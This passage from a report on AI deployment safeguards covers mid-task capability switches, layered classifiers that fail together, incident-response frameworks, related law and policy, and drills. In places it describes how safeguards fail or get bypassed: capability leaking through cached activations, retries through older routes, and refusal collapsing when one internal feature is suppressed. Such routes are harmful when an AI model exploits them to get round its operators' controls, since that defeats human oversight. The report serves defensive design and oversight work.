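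### Switching in the middle of a job

Suppose an operator switches off a model's cyber skills when an agent is four hours into testing a company's network. By then the agent may have written a working exploit into the conversation, saved it to a file and noted which servers are vulnerable. After the switch, the model may be unable to write such an exploit, but it may only need to run the existing one.

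Under Anthropic's fallback rules, when a weaker model takes over an unfinished answer that the user can already see, it receives only the text, not the stronger model's reasoning or other non-text parts. If the service delivers answers only when complete, it drops the partial answer and the weaker model starts over. On the next turn, the developer's program should also drop the earlier reasoning and any unfinished tool requests. These rules mainly keep the conversation in a valid format, but they also reduce how much of the stronger model's work passes to the weaker one.

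While a model processes a long conversation, the software stores some of the activations for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. A different model that takes over the conversation can't use this cache. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* explains that customers who retry a Fable 5 conversation on another model normally pay to cache the same text again.

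Steering the model or leaving out a module keeps the same model running, so it can still use the activations it cached while the capability was on. Unless an engineer has the software delete them, the model will draw on them when it processes new tokens. Some of the capability could leak this way even after a filter has removed the dangerous text. This follows from how caches work, but measuring how much leaks would take an experiment.

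A clean switch therefore has to reset more than the model:

- **Conversation:** run the classifier over all of it, including earlier answers, and remove what it flags, or start a new conversation.
- **Hidden reasoning and unfinished tool requests:** discard them.
- **Cached activations:** delete them and process the remaining text again in degraded mode.
- **Saved notes, files and programs:** check them before the model can read or run them.
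- **Other agents and scheduled jobs:** stop them and restart them in degraded mode.
- **Keys and logged-in sessions:** revoke those that the target capability needs.
- **Stored settings:** confirm that every server has the new ones.

Developers can easily overlook other agents when they set up a fallback. In Anthropic's system, for example, the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes while it runs. The service also keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation, but developers have to expect it to try the original model again at any time. The record saves money on requests that the classifier would probably block again, but it can't replace the classifier.

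A full reset destroys harmless work too, and may leave a server half repaired. The operator could instead let the agent finish its current step, block new tool calls, and have it write a short handover note that passes through the classifier. This delay may be unacceptable if the capability is dangerous enough.

Restoring service has a similar problem, because the blocked request stays in the conversation and can trigger another fallback. A new conversation avoids this, but the user loses the earlier context.

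### Two layers that miss the same things

Operators usually combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists five that developers rely on: data filtering, training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and tests before release. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first:

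P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each of two layers misses 1 harmful request in 100 and the misses are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the second layer instead misses a fifth of the harmful requests that the first one misses, 1 in 500 gets past both (1/100 × 1/5). That is 20 times as many, even though each layer on its own still misses 1 in 100. If that fifth comes from a weakness both layers share, eliminating all the second layer's other misses would still let 1 in 500 through.

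The difference grows when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 10% when each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and 86% when each has a 1 in 500 chance. A real attacker does better than this by looking for the shared weakness.

Published results suggest that such overlap is common. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding an output classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so the classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that reached it. These attacks came from people trying to beat the whole system, so the classifier probably misses a smaller share of ordinary harmful traffic.

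An operator can measure how often both layers fail on the same request by collecting harmful requests that got past the first layer and testing the second layer on only those. A hundred such requests are enough to tell whether the second layer misses a fifth of them or a hundredth. Directly confirming that only 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets past both layers would take about 30,000 harmful requests with none getting through.

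Layers can fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same written policy will both miss a subject that the policy leaves out, and a disguised request that gets past one may get past the other. Two filters that read their settings from the same server can both fail if that server goes down. A heavy load can make every check time out at once. Some requests may also bypass all the layers, for instance when a background program retries a failed request through an older route. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the external layers.

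Safeguards inside the model can share a weakness too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that models spread refusal over several internal features, but that suppressing just one makes refusal collapse. Quite different jailbreaks all weakened that feature. The paper's remedy is to find the feature, block it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat. This gives the model several independent ways to refuse, and jailbreaks succeeded much less often in the paper's tests.

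The safest combinations use layers that work differently. Disguised text can get past a classifier, but a bank will still reject a revoked key because it doesn't read the agent's text. For restricting knowledge, the closest equivalent is a classifier in front of a model without the relevant module, though a user could still defeat both by pasting in the missing material under a good disguise.

### Deployment corrections

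An operator also needs a plan for using its switches. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts cybersecurity incident response to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It sorts the possible responses into five kinds. It covers only models whose developer still controls access, because most of its measures can't be enforced once the weights are public.

| Kind of response | Examples |
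|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block certain users, or admit only approved ones |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of requests, users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter answers, train a capability away, reset sessions, limit autonomy |
| Use case restrictions | Forbid high-stakes uses, offer a narrower model, limit tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it |

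Capability restriction is the third kind, but switching off one capability may involve several kinds. Classifiers and unlearning are capability restrictions, taking away tools is the fourth kind, and making exceptions for approved laboratories is the first. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expect developers to combine them. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model available to approved safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem or removed the capability. Fable 5's fallback later worked similarly, but one request at a time.

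The framework includes removing a capability among the available tools, though it describes training with human feedback as only steering a model away from dangerous answers. Later experiments on unlearning are good reason to be cautious about the other training methods too.

Most of the work comes before an incident. Developers should:

- work out which threats are plausible and what evidence would trigger a response;
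- write a response plan that names the people involved and who may decide;
- train staff on likely or especially harmful events, including temporary measures for risks nobody has foreseen;
- agree on alternatives with customers whose safety depends on the model, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator;
- put the right to restrict the model into contracts.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest automatic responses where a person would be too slow, as with a filter that stops a pathogen design before it reaches the user. People must also be able to act when no automatic trigger has fired. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Letting many people use the switch makes a late response less likely but false alarms more likely. This suits a switch for one capability better than a full shutdown, because a mistaken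 use does less harm.

### What laws and policies require

European rules allow partial restriction of a model but don't require developers to prepare for it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a model's risks are unacceptable, a company that has signed the code must restrict the model's availability (for example, through usage restrictions), withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company must also leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates its safeguards, so it can't assume that its switch will always work.

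The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the Commission similar options. It may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or that it add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The provider can offer its own commitments first, and the Commission can make them binding. A provider with a tested switch for one capability could therefore offer to turn that capability off instead of withdrawing the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

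American state laws concentrate on plans and reports. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. A developer could include a capability switch in its framework, but these duties don't require one. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export controls rather than these state laws.

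China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under guidelines from September 2025, which divide incidents into four levels of severity, providers of generative AI should prepare, monitor, respond and recover. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues think the preparation is still underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for each level of dangerous capability.

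Companies' policies come closer to describing a switch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All include safeguards for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Magic, a company that builds coding models, aims to "disable dangerous capabilities" once it detects them, but the two examples in its policy are refusal training and output monitoring, which only suppress a capability. Anthropic's policy called for fixing jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in catastrophic risk, and Amazon promised "rapid remediation", but neither phrase sets a deadline in hours.

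### Drills and switching times

It is unclear whether any developer has published a drill for switching off one capability, or measured how long it takes. The closest public figures are for withdrawing whole models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams report that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Most of that time was spent noticing a problem and deciding to withdraw the model. After the formal order in June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 within about five hours.

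Switching off one capability may take longer than shutting down the whole model. Software can attach an adapter in a second, but the operator first has to detect the danger, agree on the response and, if no suitable classifier exists, build one. The operator then has to confirm that the change has reached every server and every running job. A published switching time would mean little without a list of the steps it covers.

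A useful drill would switch off one harmless subject on a copy of the live service while several agents were in the middle of jobs. Staff would time how long forbidden test requests kept succeeding by any route, including saved notes and scheduled tasks. They would then stop the classifier to see what happens to unchecked requests, and finally time the return to full service.
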